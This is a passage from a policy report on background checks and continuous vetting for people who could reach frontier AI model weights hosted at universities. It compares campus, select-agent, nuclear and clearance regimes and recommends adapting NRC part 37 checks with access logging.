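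Visa screening is the only one of the four reviews that routinely draws on intelligence and law enforcement records. But the visa officer decides whether the applicant may enter the United States to study, often several years before a professor adds the student to a project that uses a frontier model. A student who changes research topics within the same degree does not need a new visa. The State Department does not normally tell the university what it found, and American students never go through this screening.

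The third review depends on how the student is paid. A research assistant is an employee, so the university's employment rules apply. UT Austin runs a criminal check on her, while Illinois normally does not. If she wins a fellowship the following year, she may stop being an employee even though her work stays the same. UT Austin handles this with a short questionnaire for fellows, visiting students, volunteers and contractors' employees. Its questions include whether the person will be on campus and whether they need the same full access to university systems as an employee.

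Florida requires a more thorough review for some research jobs. Under *Screening foreign researchers* (Florida Statutes, 2025), a law passed in 2021, universities with research budgets of $10 million or more must screen foreign applicants for research and research-support jobs, including students, unless they are permanent residents. They must also screen Americans who are affiliated with an institution in a country of concern, such as China, Russia or Iran, or who have worked or trained there for at least a year. Applicants must list every employer since they turned 18, their publications and their current research funding. Foreign applicants must also provide their passport and visa application.

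The university's research integrity office must take reasonable steps to verify this information, including contacting employers from the past ten years, searching for publications the applicant left out, and sending the applicant's name to the FBI or another federal agency willing to examine it. The office must finish before the university interviews the applicant, makes an offer or gives them any access to research data. If the office rejects someone, it must report that person's identity to the FBI.

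The Florida review covers foreign ties, which a criminal record search misses. Its main weakness is that it starts from what applicants disclose. An undisclosed payment from abroad would not appear in a publication database, and the review does not cover debts or grievances. It can also leave out students with considerable access. The University of Florida's *Researcher and Research Support Screening* covers jobs that involve managing research data or controlling access to sensitive data, which seem to include many cluster administrators, but it exempts students in temporary jobs. A student who helps run the university's supercomputer part time may therefore skip a review that a full-time colleague had to pass. Under the same law, the University of Central Florida does cover graduate research assistants and interns.

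The last review comes when the student gets a computing account. After the principal investigator asks for the student to be added, the computing center typically confirms the student's identity, usually through a university login, and has the student accept its rules of use. It does not normally ask whether anyone has run a background check. Many large university clusters also serve researchers from other institutions, so a student may have an account without ever having worked or studied at the host university, and its hiring rules don't apply to that student.

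Some graduate students are vetted and others hardly at all. A foreign student who works as a research assistant in Florida may have gone through a consular interview, a criminal check and a review of ten years of employment. An American student on a fellowship at Illinois could get access to everything in a project folder after an admissions review and a request from a professor. Every user needs an account, whoever pays them, but the center asks the fewest questions about users' pasts when it grants one.

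### Vendor engineers and temporary staff

Many of the people who keep a research computer running work for hardware vendors, software companies or staffing agencies. A university can check these people itself, require their employers to do it, or do neither.

The University of Illinois generally does not require background checks unless the work is security-sensitive. Texas State University's *UPPS 04.04.17* excludes contractors and vendors, although a contract could still require checks. UT Tyler's *4.15.2 Criminal Background Check* makes staffing agencies responsible for checking the temporary workers they supply. The University of Central Florida's *Background Check Policy FAQ 2019* requires agency workers and contractors to provide certification that they have passed a check defined in state law.

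The University of Texas System takes a more systematic approach: its institutions must review each proposed contract and decide whether to require criminal checks, taking into account whether the contractor will have access to university computer systems or confidential information. Under its questionnaire, UT Austin accepts a comparable check from the contractor's employer, or a current federal security clearance, when deciding whether to run its own.

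A large vendor may screen its engineers more thoroughly than a university would, so relying on the employer makes sense. But the university receives only a certificate or a contract clause, and it may not know how old the check is or what the vendor treats as disqualifying. Vendors also send whoever is available, so a certificate for the engineer who installed a storage system does not cover the one who later logs in remotely to repair it. If that engineer works from another country, an American records check would be nearly useless. A hosting facility could ask for the names of approved engineers in advance, but few universities would have much reason to do this for ordinary research data.

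### What federal research-security rules add

Federal research-security rules give universities more duties but require little additional screening. President Trump signed the main document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), in January 2021. It directs funding agencies to require a research-security program at every institution that receives more than $50 million a year in federal science and engineering support. The program must cover cybersecurity, foreign travel security, insider threat awareness and, where appropriate, export control training. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued guidelines in July 2024 and left agencies to implement them.

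None of these elements requires a background check. NSPM-33 relies mainly on disclosure. Researchers who seek federal grants must report their outside positions, affiliations and sources of support, including foreign ones, so that agencies can spot conflicts. Those who make false statements can lose their funding or be prosecuted. Agencies usually require these reports from principal investigators and other senior people named in a proposal, so most graduate students and nearly all system administrators file nothing. The memorandum also requires the Departments of State and Homeland Security to keep their vetting of foreign students and researchers in line with changing risks, but that vetting happens outside the university.

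A second set of rules covers controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified information that law or policy requires the government, or anyone holding it on the government's behalf, to protect. Technical data from a Defense Department contract is a common example. Universities that store CUI generally have to follow NIST SP 800-171, a security standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many have built separate, more secure clusters for CUI, and one of these would be a natural place to keep a company's weights.

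The 2020 version of the standard has 110 requirements, two of which are about personnel security. One is to screen people before giving them access to systems that contain CUI, and the other is to protect those systems when people leave or change jobs, for instance by closing accounts and collecting keys. Under a separate requirement, the organization must also supervise maintenance workers who lack the necessary authorization, which would apply to a visiting vendor engineer. NIST's May 2024 revision added a requirement to rescreen people under conditions that the organization sets.

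The screening requirement gives almost no detail on how to screen people. The accompanying discussion describes the aim as assessing a person's conduct, integrity, judgment, loyalty, reliability and stability, and refers to whatever laws, policies and criteria apply to the position. It does not specify which records to search, how many years to cover, which findings should exclude someone, or whether a university may accept a vendor's certificate. The 2024 version also lets the organization, or the agency that imposes the standard, decide how quickly to cut off a departing user's access.

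Suppose one university runs a $29 criminal check on everyone with an account on its cluster for controlled unclassified information (CUI), and another interviews each user and looks into foreign ties, debts and past employment. Both could plausibly meet the NIST 800-171 screening requirement if they followed their own written procedures. A developer that asked only for "NIST 800-171 compliance" in a hosting contract might get either level of screening.

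The standard improves on usual practice in one respect, by tying screening to system access, so a graduate student on a fellowship needs screening just as a staff member does. But a company's weights would not normally become CUI or classified just because a university stored them, so the developer would have to write the standard into the contract and describe the screening it wanted.

### Legal limits on checks

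A university that wanted to screen more people more thoroughly would have to comply with employment law. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law, applies when an employer buys a background report from a vendor, even if the report contains no credit information. The employer must tell the candidate in a separate document that it may obtain a report, and get written permission. Before it rejects someone because of the report, it must provide a copy and a summary of the person's rights, then allow a reasonable time to respond, which is at least five business days at the University of California. After the decision, the employer must send a second notice that names the vendor and explains how to dispute errors. States can add their own rules, as California does for investigative reports.

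Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can break the law unintentionally if a rule excludes one group far more often than others and has no sound connection to the job. In 2012 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law, advised employers to weigh the seriousness of an offense, the time since it happened and the nature of the job. Illinois and California include the same factors in their reviews. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcement against this kind of unintentional discrimination a low priority, but applicants can still sue.

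A university should be able to explain why a particular finding matters for someone with access to weights. A recent conviction for computer fraud or theft of trade secrets is much easier to connect to a storage engineer's job than a ten-year-old drug conviction, although the drug conviction could count against someone applying for a security clearance. Foreign nationality is a poor substitute for such findings, and federal immigration law generally bars employers from rejecting citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

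Universities mostly cannot use some of the methods used in security clearances. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers, including private universities, from screening applicants with polygraphs. The act exempts state institutions, but University of California policy forbids polygraphs for everyone except candidates for police jobs. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer cannot ask about an applicant's mental health before making a job offer. Between the offer and the start of work, it may ask only if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. Once the person starts work, any such question must relate to the job.

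Students who are not employees fall partly outside these rules, but federal law does not prevent a university from checking them. A vendor can prepare a report on anyone who gives it written instructions. A computing center could therefore require consent to a check for an account on a particular cluster, as long as it applied the requirement evenly and let people correct mistakes. If graduate workers have a union, the university might first have to bargain over the change. It would also have to find the money, since Illinois warns departments that some research grants cannot be used for background checks.

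## Where universities already vet students: pathogens, radioactive sources, reactors and classified work

A doctoral student on a fellowship can get an account on some university supercomputers with little more than a professor's request. Before the same student could work with plague bacteria, the FBI would have to search its records for her name. On campus, federal law requires such checks for research on the most dangerous pathogens, the use of large radioactive sources, work inside a research reactor, and classified projects. These checks are the nearest precedent for vetting people who would work with model weights at a university, and they vary widely in depth.

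### Select agents: an FBI check for anyone who can reach the freezer

The US government keeps a list of "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health, such as anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin. A 2002 law, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, requires the Attorney General to assess everyone who needs access to them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers laboratories and approves the people who work in them.

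A student joining a registered laboratory sends the FBI a form and her fingerprints. The FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group then searches electronic records, a check called a security risk assessment, and CDC or APHIS uses the results to decide whether to approve her. The process usually takes weeks. The eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, the current text of the federal rule, limits approval to three years. The university's responsible official, the employee who answers to the government for the program, can request faster handling for an emergency or a short visit by a prominent researcher.

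Federal criminal law denies access to people convicted of or under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, people with a dishonorable discharge, and people who are in the country unlawfully. It also excludes citizens of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran, unless they are permanent residents. A doctoral student from China or India can therefore be approved, but could not get a security clearance. CDC and APHIS may refuse others, for instance someone whom an intelligence agency reasonably suspects of acting for a foreign power, and anyone they refuse can appeal.

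At the end of 2024, 8,902 people held approvals from the Federal Select Agent Program, according to its annual report. Universities and colleges made up 36 percent of the 230 registered institutions and had more approved people than any other type. The program granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and the FBI identified 18 people whom the law barred, or about one for every 230 approvals. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had a serious conviction, and three used illegal drugs. Four people appealed, and all lost.

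The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reviewed the FBI's part of the program and judged that it had effective management controls and gave a clear standard for access. A fixed list of exclusions makes the check quick and consistent, but also narrow. Nobody calls a former employer or asks about debts, and the only question about foreign ties is whether a government agency already suspects something.

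The rule covers an unusually broad group of people. A person counts as having access if she can carry, use or manipulate an agent, or could gain possession of one. The program's guidance, *Security Risk Assessments*, applies this to laboratories that only store agents, so anyone who can get into the freezers needs approval, even someone who never runs an experiment. Cleaners and repair technicians without approval may enter only if an approved person stays with them throughout.

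The first select agent rules, issued in December 2002, gave laboratories already working with the agents until November 12, 2003, to get their staff through the assessment. According to APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005), CDC and APHIS changed the rules nine days before the deadline to allow provisional access, because the Attorney General had not finished the assessments. A new vetting requirement for people who already work with weights could create a similar backlog, and the facility would have to decide whether to suspend the research or let unvetted staff continue it.

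### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After almost seven years, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines there since 1980 and had helped the FBI with the early stages of its investigation. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

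The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010 and published a summary concluding that Ivins had acted alone. It based this partly on rare mutations in the mailed anthrax, which investigators matched to a flask of spores that Ivins had made and looked after. It also cited laboratory entry records, which showed that he had spent unusually long evenings alone in the containment area shortly before each mailing, and his failure to give investigators a convincing reason for being there.

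The FBI had asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review its laboratory work. Their committee reported in February 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the mailed anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with the flask but did not prove it was the source, and the committee thought the Justice Department had overstated their strength. The committee also found that the spores in the letters could not have come straight from the flask, so someone must have grown a new batch in between. It took no position on whether Ivins was guilty. The Justice Department answered that its case had never depended on the science alone.

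The evidence about what Ivins's employer knew, or could have known, is stronger. A federal judge allowed a panel made up mainly of psychiatrists to read his sealed treatment records. The panel concluded that when the Army hired him, he already had a psychiatric history serious enough to disqualify him from a clearance if anyone had examined it. Some of this information was in his medical file, and the panel found that the Army could have obtained the rest. The panel accepted the Justice Department's view that he sent the anthrax letters, so hindsight may have influenced how it interpreted his behavior, but the contents of the file do not depend on his guilt.

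In 2002 Ivins also admitted that he had tested his office area for anthrax the previous December, found what he took to be contamination, and cleaned it up without telling anyone. The Army investigated, and he kept his access. His superiors restricted it only in late 2007, after FBI agents had searched his home.

The FBI's records check would not have stopped Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, because he had no criminal conviction and no court had committed him to an institution. From late 2003, the law required this check for everyone with access to anthrax, so he must have passed at least one while the FBI was investigating the letters.

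### Tier 1, and what scientists objected to

After the FBI named Ivins, officials considered requiring a nationwide reliability program for biologists, similar to the one for people who handle nuclear weapons. Scientists objected that no test could pick out a future attacker. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts that advises the government, recommended against such a program in 2009. The board found little evidence that the program would work and expected it to drive people out of the field. It wanted laboratory leaders to build a culture in which people report worrying behavior. A National Academies committee reached a similar view the same year.

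Researchers also had reason to fear the cost of further rules. A 2010 study by Dias and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. The number of papers and scientists in the field had grown, helped by a surge of federal money, and collaboration had spread. But each paper took roughly two to five times as much research funding as before. This is a crude measure of the rules' effect, because a sudden increase in grants would probably raise the funding per paper under any rules.

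As a compromise, President Obama signed Executive Order 13546 in July 2010, which told agencies to identify the most dangerous agents and protect those more strictly. The resulting rule, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), created a new category, Tier 1, for the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse and mass casualties, and removed some others from the list. Tier 1 includes anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola. In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered institutions had at least one Tier 1 agent.

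People who work with a Tier 1 agent need the FBI assessment and then a second approval from their own institution. The institution must assess their suitability before giving them access and keep assessing it for as long as they have access. It must also restrict who can enter the laboratory outside normal working hours, a rule that covers evenings like those Ivins spent alone in his laboratory.

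The rule lets each institution decide what its suitability assessment includes, which avoided the uniform program that scientists had opposed. One university might interview the student, call her former supervisors and ask an occupational health clinic for its opinion, while another might do little more than verify her résumé. As a result, outsiders can't tell how carefully a given university would have looked into someone like Ivins.

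### Radioactive sources: the university's own investigation

Hospitals and universities use strong radioactive sources to irradiate blood, sterilize samples and study how cells respond to radiation. A thief could use one to contaminate a city district. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear materials, ranks the sources by danger and applies special rules to the two most dangerous categories, 1 and 2. The NRC issued these rules, part 37 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in March 2013 under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress had amended in 2005 to extend fingerprinting to more people.

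Under part 37, the university, as the licensee, must investigate the background of anyone whose duties require unescorted access before granting it. The eCFR's *Background Investigations and Access Authorization Program* requires the investigation to cover the past seven years, or the time since the person turned 18 if that is shorter. The university checks her identity documents, sends her fingerprints to the FBI through the NRC, and confirms her education and her employment with each employer. It asks references, who normally cannot be relatives, whether she is trustworthy and reliable. As far as possible, it must also find information that does not come from her, for instance by talking to people she did not name.

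This investigation covers much more than an ordinary campus check and can take longer. The rule sets no overall deadline, but if a former employer does not respond, the university must allow at least ten business days before it records the lack of response and tries another source. A student who has had several jobs will probably wait a few weeks.

The decision is made by a reviewing official at the university, who must have passed the same investigation and cannot appoint other reviewing officials. Part 37 has no list of disqualifying crimes, so the official weighs all the information gathered and records the reasons for the decision. The official cannot refuse someone solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal or dismissed charges, or an arrest more than a year old whose outcome is unknown. The university may not use the FBI's information to discriminate by national origin, race,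 religion, sex or age. It must let the applicant correct mistakes before a final refusal, tell her the grounds, and review the decision if she asks.

Part 37 also has sensible rules for people whom someone else has already vetted. A current federal security clearance replaces the whole investigation. A favorable select-agent assessment from the past five years replaces the fingerprint check but not the calls to employers. The university can accept a visiting engineer from an outside company if the company is a licensee, investigated the engineer under the same rules and confirms this in writing. The company's check must then cover the same things as the university's own, which an ordinary vendor certificate does not guarantee.

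About 80,000 category 1 and 2 quantities of material are in use across the country, according to NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026). The number of people who can reach this material without an escort is less certain.

The same document, published in April 2026, proposes to loosen the rules. President Trump had ordered the NRC in May 2025 to revise its regulations wholesale. Among other things, the NRC wants to stop requiring a new fingerprint check every ten years, because in the 13 years since the requirement began, no recheck had led a licensee to take away anyone's access. This could mean that people with access seldom commit crimes, that a search of FBI records once a decade is a poor way to notice when someone changes, or that employers act on an arrest long before the recheck is due. The NRC's argument relies on the last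 possibility, because reviewing officials can already withdraw access at any time. The ten-year requirement was still in the regulations in mid-August 2026.

### Research reactors: fingerprints for some, a classroom next door

About 30 research and test reactors operate in the United States, most of them at universities. Students train on them and use their neutrons for experiments. Many are in teaching buildings without a clear boundary around the reactor, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide which people passing through needed vetting.

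Before September 2001, NRC rules did not require university research reactors to run background checks. The reactors introduced checks voluntarily from 2002 to 2004, but some took no fingerprints, partly because of university rules. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 then required fingerprinting for anyone with unescorted access. The NRC imposed this by order in 2007 and made it permanent with a 2012 rule published in the Federal Register, *Requirements for Fingerprint-Based Criminal History Records Checks for Individuals Seeking Unescorted Access*. The requirement is now in section 73.57 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

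The final rule requires fingerprints only from people who could reach the reactor's fuel and other significant nuclear material unescorted, or who could enter an area with equipment whose failure might expose the public to radiation. An NRC-approved official reads the FBI's report and decides whether the person is trustworthy and reliable. As under part 37, there is no list of findings that automatically disqualify someone. The FBI search is the only investigation the rule requires, so a decision can be quick, although the official may investigate further and many do.

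Universities and their reactor association opposed parts of this rule. They argued that the 2007 orders already worked, that the NRC had not justified adding vital equipment to the criteria, and that more paperwork would keep students and researchers away. Some warned that small reactors short of money might close. One commenter knew of no attempted theft or sabotage by anyone who had not been fingerprinted. The NRC agreed that there was no current, specific and credible threat to these reactors but said the law required fingerprinting. It did not waive the fees, but it exempted state and federal employees who had already had an equivalent check, gave universities 180 days to comply instead of the proposed 120, and let reactors accept checks done by other reactors.

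Another commenter objected that an FBI search of a foreign student's fingerprints shows almost nothing about the student's life before arriving in the United States, so it gives the illusion of a thorough check. The commenter suggested asking the student's home country for records and searching the terrorist watch list. The NRC agreed that the search probably covers only domestic crimes, but declined to add further checks, saying that the law called only for fingerprints and that universities could do more if they wanted.

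In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed revising its security rules, including those on access authorization. The proposal was apparently not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the president's order. Congress imposed the basic fingerprint requirement, so the NRC has little room to drop it.

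### Cleared university laboratories

A university that wants to do classified research joins the National Industrial Security Program, which President George H. W. Bush created by executive order in 1993. The program's rules, in part 117 of Title 32, apply to both universities and defense companies. A government agency or a cleared contractor must first sponsor the university for a facility clearance for a particular contract that requires classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the university for foreign control or influence and clears its senior official, its security officer and the person in charge of its insider threat program.

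The student's own clearance works much as it does at a national laboratory, with the same questionnaire, investigations and guidelines. In 2024, the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases took roughly eight months on average, though interim eligibility can let some people start sooner. As with Q and L clearances, only people whose work needs a clearance can get one, and foreign students almost never can.

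For these reasons, cleared students are unusual outside a few dedicated laboratories. Johns Hopkins and Penn State each run a large one for defense research, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology does its classified work at Lincoln Laboratory, away from the main campus. Many universities don't accept classified projects on campus because students need to publish their theses. Universities run only a small share of the roughly 12,500 cleared facilities that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees.

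Part 117 would give a hosting facility the deepest staff investigations available on a campus, but like Q and L clearances, it does not cover a company's unclassified weights. A university could put weights in an existing cleared laboratory, as Los Alamos did when it ran an OpenAI model on a classified network, but that would shut out most of the graduate students who might want to study the model.

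### Which regime suits weights

| | Who decides | What excludes a person | Could a university apply it to weights now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agents | CDC or APHIS, after an FBI search | A fixed legal list, or federal suspicion | No, the FBI would need a new law |
| Tier 1 agents | The same agencies, then the university | The same, plus the university's judgment | Only the university's part |
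| Radioactive sources | A reviewing official at the university | The official's judgment | Yes, except the FBI search |
| Research reactors | An NRC-approved official at the university | The official's judgment | Hardly, since the FBI search is all it requires |
| Classified work | A federal adjudicator | National guidelines, and usually foreign citizenship | No, unless the weights become classified |

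Part 37 transfers best to facilities that host model weights. A university can do almost all of it without federal help, and none of it depends on secrecy. It makes one named person responsible for each decision and gives the applicant a way to respond. A developer could copy its list of checks into a hosting contract. That would be far more exact than requiring the university to follow NIST SP 800-171, the federal standard that requires screening without defining it. Part 37's rule against discriminating by national origin also suits a field with many students from abroad.

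Applying part 37's checks to model weights would require some changes. Universities send fingerprints for part 37 through the NRC because a law allows it. No such law exists for weights, so a university would normally have to buy a commercial records search, which is less complete. The reviewing official would also need to ask about foreign employers, funding and obligations, since part 37 covers them only if they turn up in seven years of job history. Florida's research screening law already makes universities ask most of these questions.

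The definition of access should come from the select-agent rule, which includes the ability to gain possession. Part 37 covers people whose duties require access, which could easily be read too narrowly. A storage engineer's duties may never require her to open a weights file, and a professor may never log in to the cluster, but she could gain possession of the weights through her administrator account and he could do so by adding himself to the project group. The reactor rule requires fingerprinting for people who can reach the fuel, but not for those who only attend a lecture in the same building. A university could likewise vet the people who can reach the weights without vetting every user of the cluster.

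The rules for physical materials all assume that a theft leaves something missing, but weights can be stolen by copying them. In 2024 registered laboratories reported nine losses of select agents and no thefts. One loss turned out to be recoverable, and the other eight resulted from poor record-keeping. The system worked in that someone counted the vials and noticed a difference. Part 37 also relies on counting. It requires licensees to verify each week that their category 2 sources are present, a check the NRC introduced specifically to shorten the time an insider's theft could go unnoticed. The NRC now wants to drop the check, partly because many sources are in daily use and their users would notice if one disappeared.

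Because copying leaves the original weights in place, a weekly check that they are present would pass every time.

Anthrax is the physical material most like weights in this respect, because a thief can grow a new stock from a tiny sample without visibly depleting the original flask. If the FBI was right about Ivins, his theft left no gap in the inventory. Investigators had to trace the mailed spores through their mutations, and the National Academies considered the match inconclusive. Copies of weights are identical to the original, so a stolen copy would be even harder to trace, unless the developer gives each facility a slightly different version and can recognize it later.

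A university that adapts part 37 for model weights therefore needs a substitute for the inventory. The nearest equivalent is to log every read of the weights and every large transfer off the machine, and to have someone other than the cluster's administrators review the log. Otherwise, if the reviewing official wrongly approved someone for access, the university might not find out until the model turned up elsewhere.

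## Checks that continue after hiring: continuous vetting, reliability programs and monitoring

Checks at hiring cannot reveal a debt or grievance that develops later. An employer can look for such changes by searching outside records repeatedly, having supervisors and doctors reassess employees, or monitoring what employees do on its computers. The US government does all of this for people who work with nuclear weapons and much less for most other laboratory staff. Universities log activity on their computers but seldom recheck staff after hiring them.

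### From a record to a decision

Continuous vetting means automated searches of outside records for as long as a person holds a clearance or a position of trust. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which also conducts background investigations, runs the main service.

An agency first enrolls a person by loading their details into the system. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) runs its own system, which stores names, birth dates, Social Security numbers, addresses, passport details and search results. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, the searches cover criminal, terrorism, financial and credit records, foreign travel and public records. Some data providers send a notice whenever a record changes, while DCSA searches others on a schedule or after a particular event. The FBI's Rap Back service, for example, reports changes to someone's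 criminal record in real time. DCSA extended the service to more contractor employees in February (DCSA, 2026).

A record triggers an alert only if it crosses a set threshold, and a misdemeanor arrest can be enough. An analyst then checks that the record concerns the right person, that it meets the threshold, and that nobody has already considered it. These details come from *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting*, a post on a job board for cleared workers, so they are less authoritative than DCSA's own pages.

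If the alert is valid, investigators gather the facts, and adjudicators then uphold, suspend or revoke the clearance (DCSA, 2022). DCSA may also work with the person to fix the problem before it grows, such as through a repayment plan for a debt. The Department of Energy would decide on Q and L clearances under its own review procedures.

The process can be fast. In the summer of 2021, DCSA received an alert about a fugitive warrant for attempted murder one day after the incident. Its staff validated the alert immediately and passed it on, according to the Department of War (the Defense Department). Under the old system of reinvestigations, the warrant might have gone unnoticed for years.

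Continuous vetting is best at finding problems that are already recorded in a database, such as a court warrant. Its searches cannot detect a grievance, an offer from a rival company or a cash payment unless somebody reports it. Someone who plans to copy a model's weights may not have done anything that a court, bank or border officer would record.

The searches can also lapse between jobs. Since April 2026, a person who leaves one employer in the Defense Department's clearance database stays enrolled in continuous vetting for 45 days, according to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting updates with DISS release 14.5* (2026). If no new employer claims the person in that time, the searches stop, although the person normally remains eligible for a clearance. A later claim by a new employer restarts the searches automatically, without new forms. The change does not yet apply outside the Defense Department,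 but any laboratory that hires someone after a long break between cleared jobs should not assume that the searches continued throughout.

### Enrollment, alerts and a late computer system

Officials first called these searches continuous evaluation and used them to supplement reinvestigations. Trusted Workforce 2.0, the overhaul of federal vetting that began in 2018, replaced reinvestigations with these searches. The Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders by late 2021.

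The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), published by the officials in charge of the reform, states that DCSA stopped offering reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. The change appears to supersede the five-year reinvestigations that Sandia National Laboratories still describes to Q and L holders, although clearance holders must still update their questionnaire every five years.

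By then the government had enrolled 78 percent of the people the reform should eventually cover. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported that about 948,000 industry employees were enrolled, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a total of about 3.8 million. It also reported that the Department of Energy has nearly 121,000 cleared people.

In its report for the end of 2025, the Performance Accountability Council said that every 100 enrolled people generate about 1.13 new alerts per quarter that need action. A facility with 200 enrolled staff could therefore expect two or three a quarter, few enough for a small security office to handle. DCSA estimates that it now learns of problems three years earlier for people in high-risk positions and seven years earlier for those in moderate-risk ones, which is about what one would expect when constant searches replace a check every five or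 ten years.

An early alert helps only if someone investigates it. Alerts that need review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Between April and June 2026, the number of alerts waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

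Much of the trouble comes from the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), the computer system meant to support the reform. In *Personnel Vetting*, Czyz (2026) described its delays to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The Defense Department began building NBIS in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. It missed that date and several later ones, then paused the project in early 2024 to rethink it. By then it had spent nearly $2.4 billion on NBIS and the old systems it has to keep running, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion through 2031.

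GAO now considers the cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. The program has not identified which tasks determine the finishing date or analyzed the risk of delay across the whole project. Program officials replied that these methods do not suit their flexible approach to software development. They aim to finish by September 2027. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted continuous vetting. The officials in charge of the reform have moved its completion from 2026 to 2028, and in the summer of 2026 they rated their own progress on managing risk as "Poor."

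The Defense Department took on the project after intruders broke into the Office of Personnel Management's systems in 2015 and compromised information on more than 22 million people, including their vetting files. A foreign intelligence service could use such files to decide whom to approach, so a university that compiles detailed files on its staff would create a similar risk.

### Uncleared staff at the national laboratories

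Most of the Department of Energy's uncleared staff are probably not in continuous vetting yet. The Performance Accountability Council's figures do not list the Department separately, so this estimate is based on the reform's categories. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) reports that the council says it has enrolled everyone in a national security position, which should include holders of Q and L clearances. For other staff, enrollment depends on how much risk the agency assigns to the job.

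Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) uses a position's risk rating to choose the questionnaire and investigation for a federal badge. Moderate- and high-risk jobs that do not affect national security are "public trust" positions, and an administrator with wide powers over an unclassified cluster could well hold one. By June 2026, agencies across the government had enrolled 54 percent of public trust staff in continuous vetting. The original target was to enroll all of them by October 2025, and the council now expects to be mostly finished by the end of 2026. Agencies will not begin enrolling people in low-risk positions until the summer of 2027, and the deadline for the whole workforce is September 2028.

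This timetable does not cover people who never had a federal investigation. Berkeley Lab does not require most of its staff to have the federal badge, so many employees and nearly all visiting researchers there could remain uncovered after 2028. A laboratory that hosted weights could close part of the gap by asking the Department to rate every job with unilateral access as a public trust position. That would cover its administrators and storage engineers, but probably not a visiting student with an account in the project group.

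Universities cannot enroll their staff in the government's service for ordinary jobs. Commercial vendors sell repeated searches of criminal records, but these don't include the terrorism and foreign travel data that the government can use.

### The Human Reliability Program

Arrests and unpaid debts are often late signs of trouble. For its most dangerous work, the Department of Energy also relies on people who see the employee in person. Its Human Reliability Program covers people with access to certain nuclear materials, nuclear explosive devices and the facilities that contain them. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) cites officials as saying that many of the Department's clearance holders are in the program and that most of these work for contractors.

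Part 712 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the rules for the US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program. An employee needs a Q clearance to enter. Every year, her supervisor reviews her conduct, medical staff assess her health, and a psychologist interviews her. A manager and federal security staff then consider the results. She also takes a written psychological test at least every three years, and random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months. The reviewers look for anything that could impair her judgment or reliability, including physical illness, a mental or personality disorder, drinking, illegal drugs and the misuse of legal ones.

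If a supervisor has reason to believe a worker is no longer reliable, he must take her off the work immediately and make sure she loses access to the material. The Department treats this as a precaution while it examines the case, and it does not count as a finding against her or reduce her pay. A hosting facility could copy this part of the program cheaply. Supervisors are more likely to act on a vague worry if they can suspend someone's access to the weights for two weeks without accusing her of anything or harming her career.

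The rest of the program would be harder to transfer. It works best where a supervisor sees the same few people every day. A professor may not meet a student for weeks and may know little about her life. Employees who fear for their jobs may also hide an illness or avoid treatment. The advisers who rejected a similar program for biologists in 2009 doubted that it would work. Employment law requires health questions to current staff to relate to the job, which is easier to show for someone who handles plutonium than for someone who is responsible for a file of model weights.

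### Insider-threat programs

In 2010 a US Army intelligence analyst, Chelsea Manning, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of classified documents. President Obama responded in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587, which requires each federal agency to run a program against insider threats to classified information and name a senior official to oversee it. The order also created the National Insider Threat Task Force, which issued 26 minimum standards in 2012.

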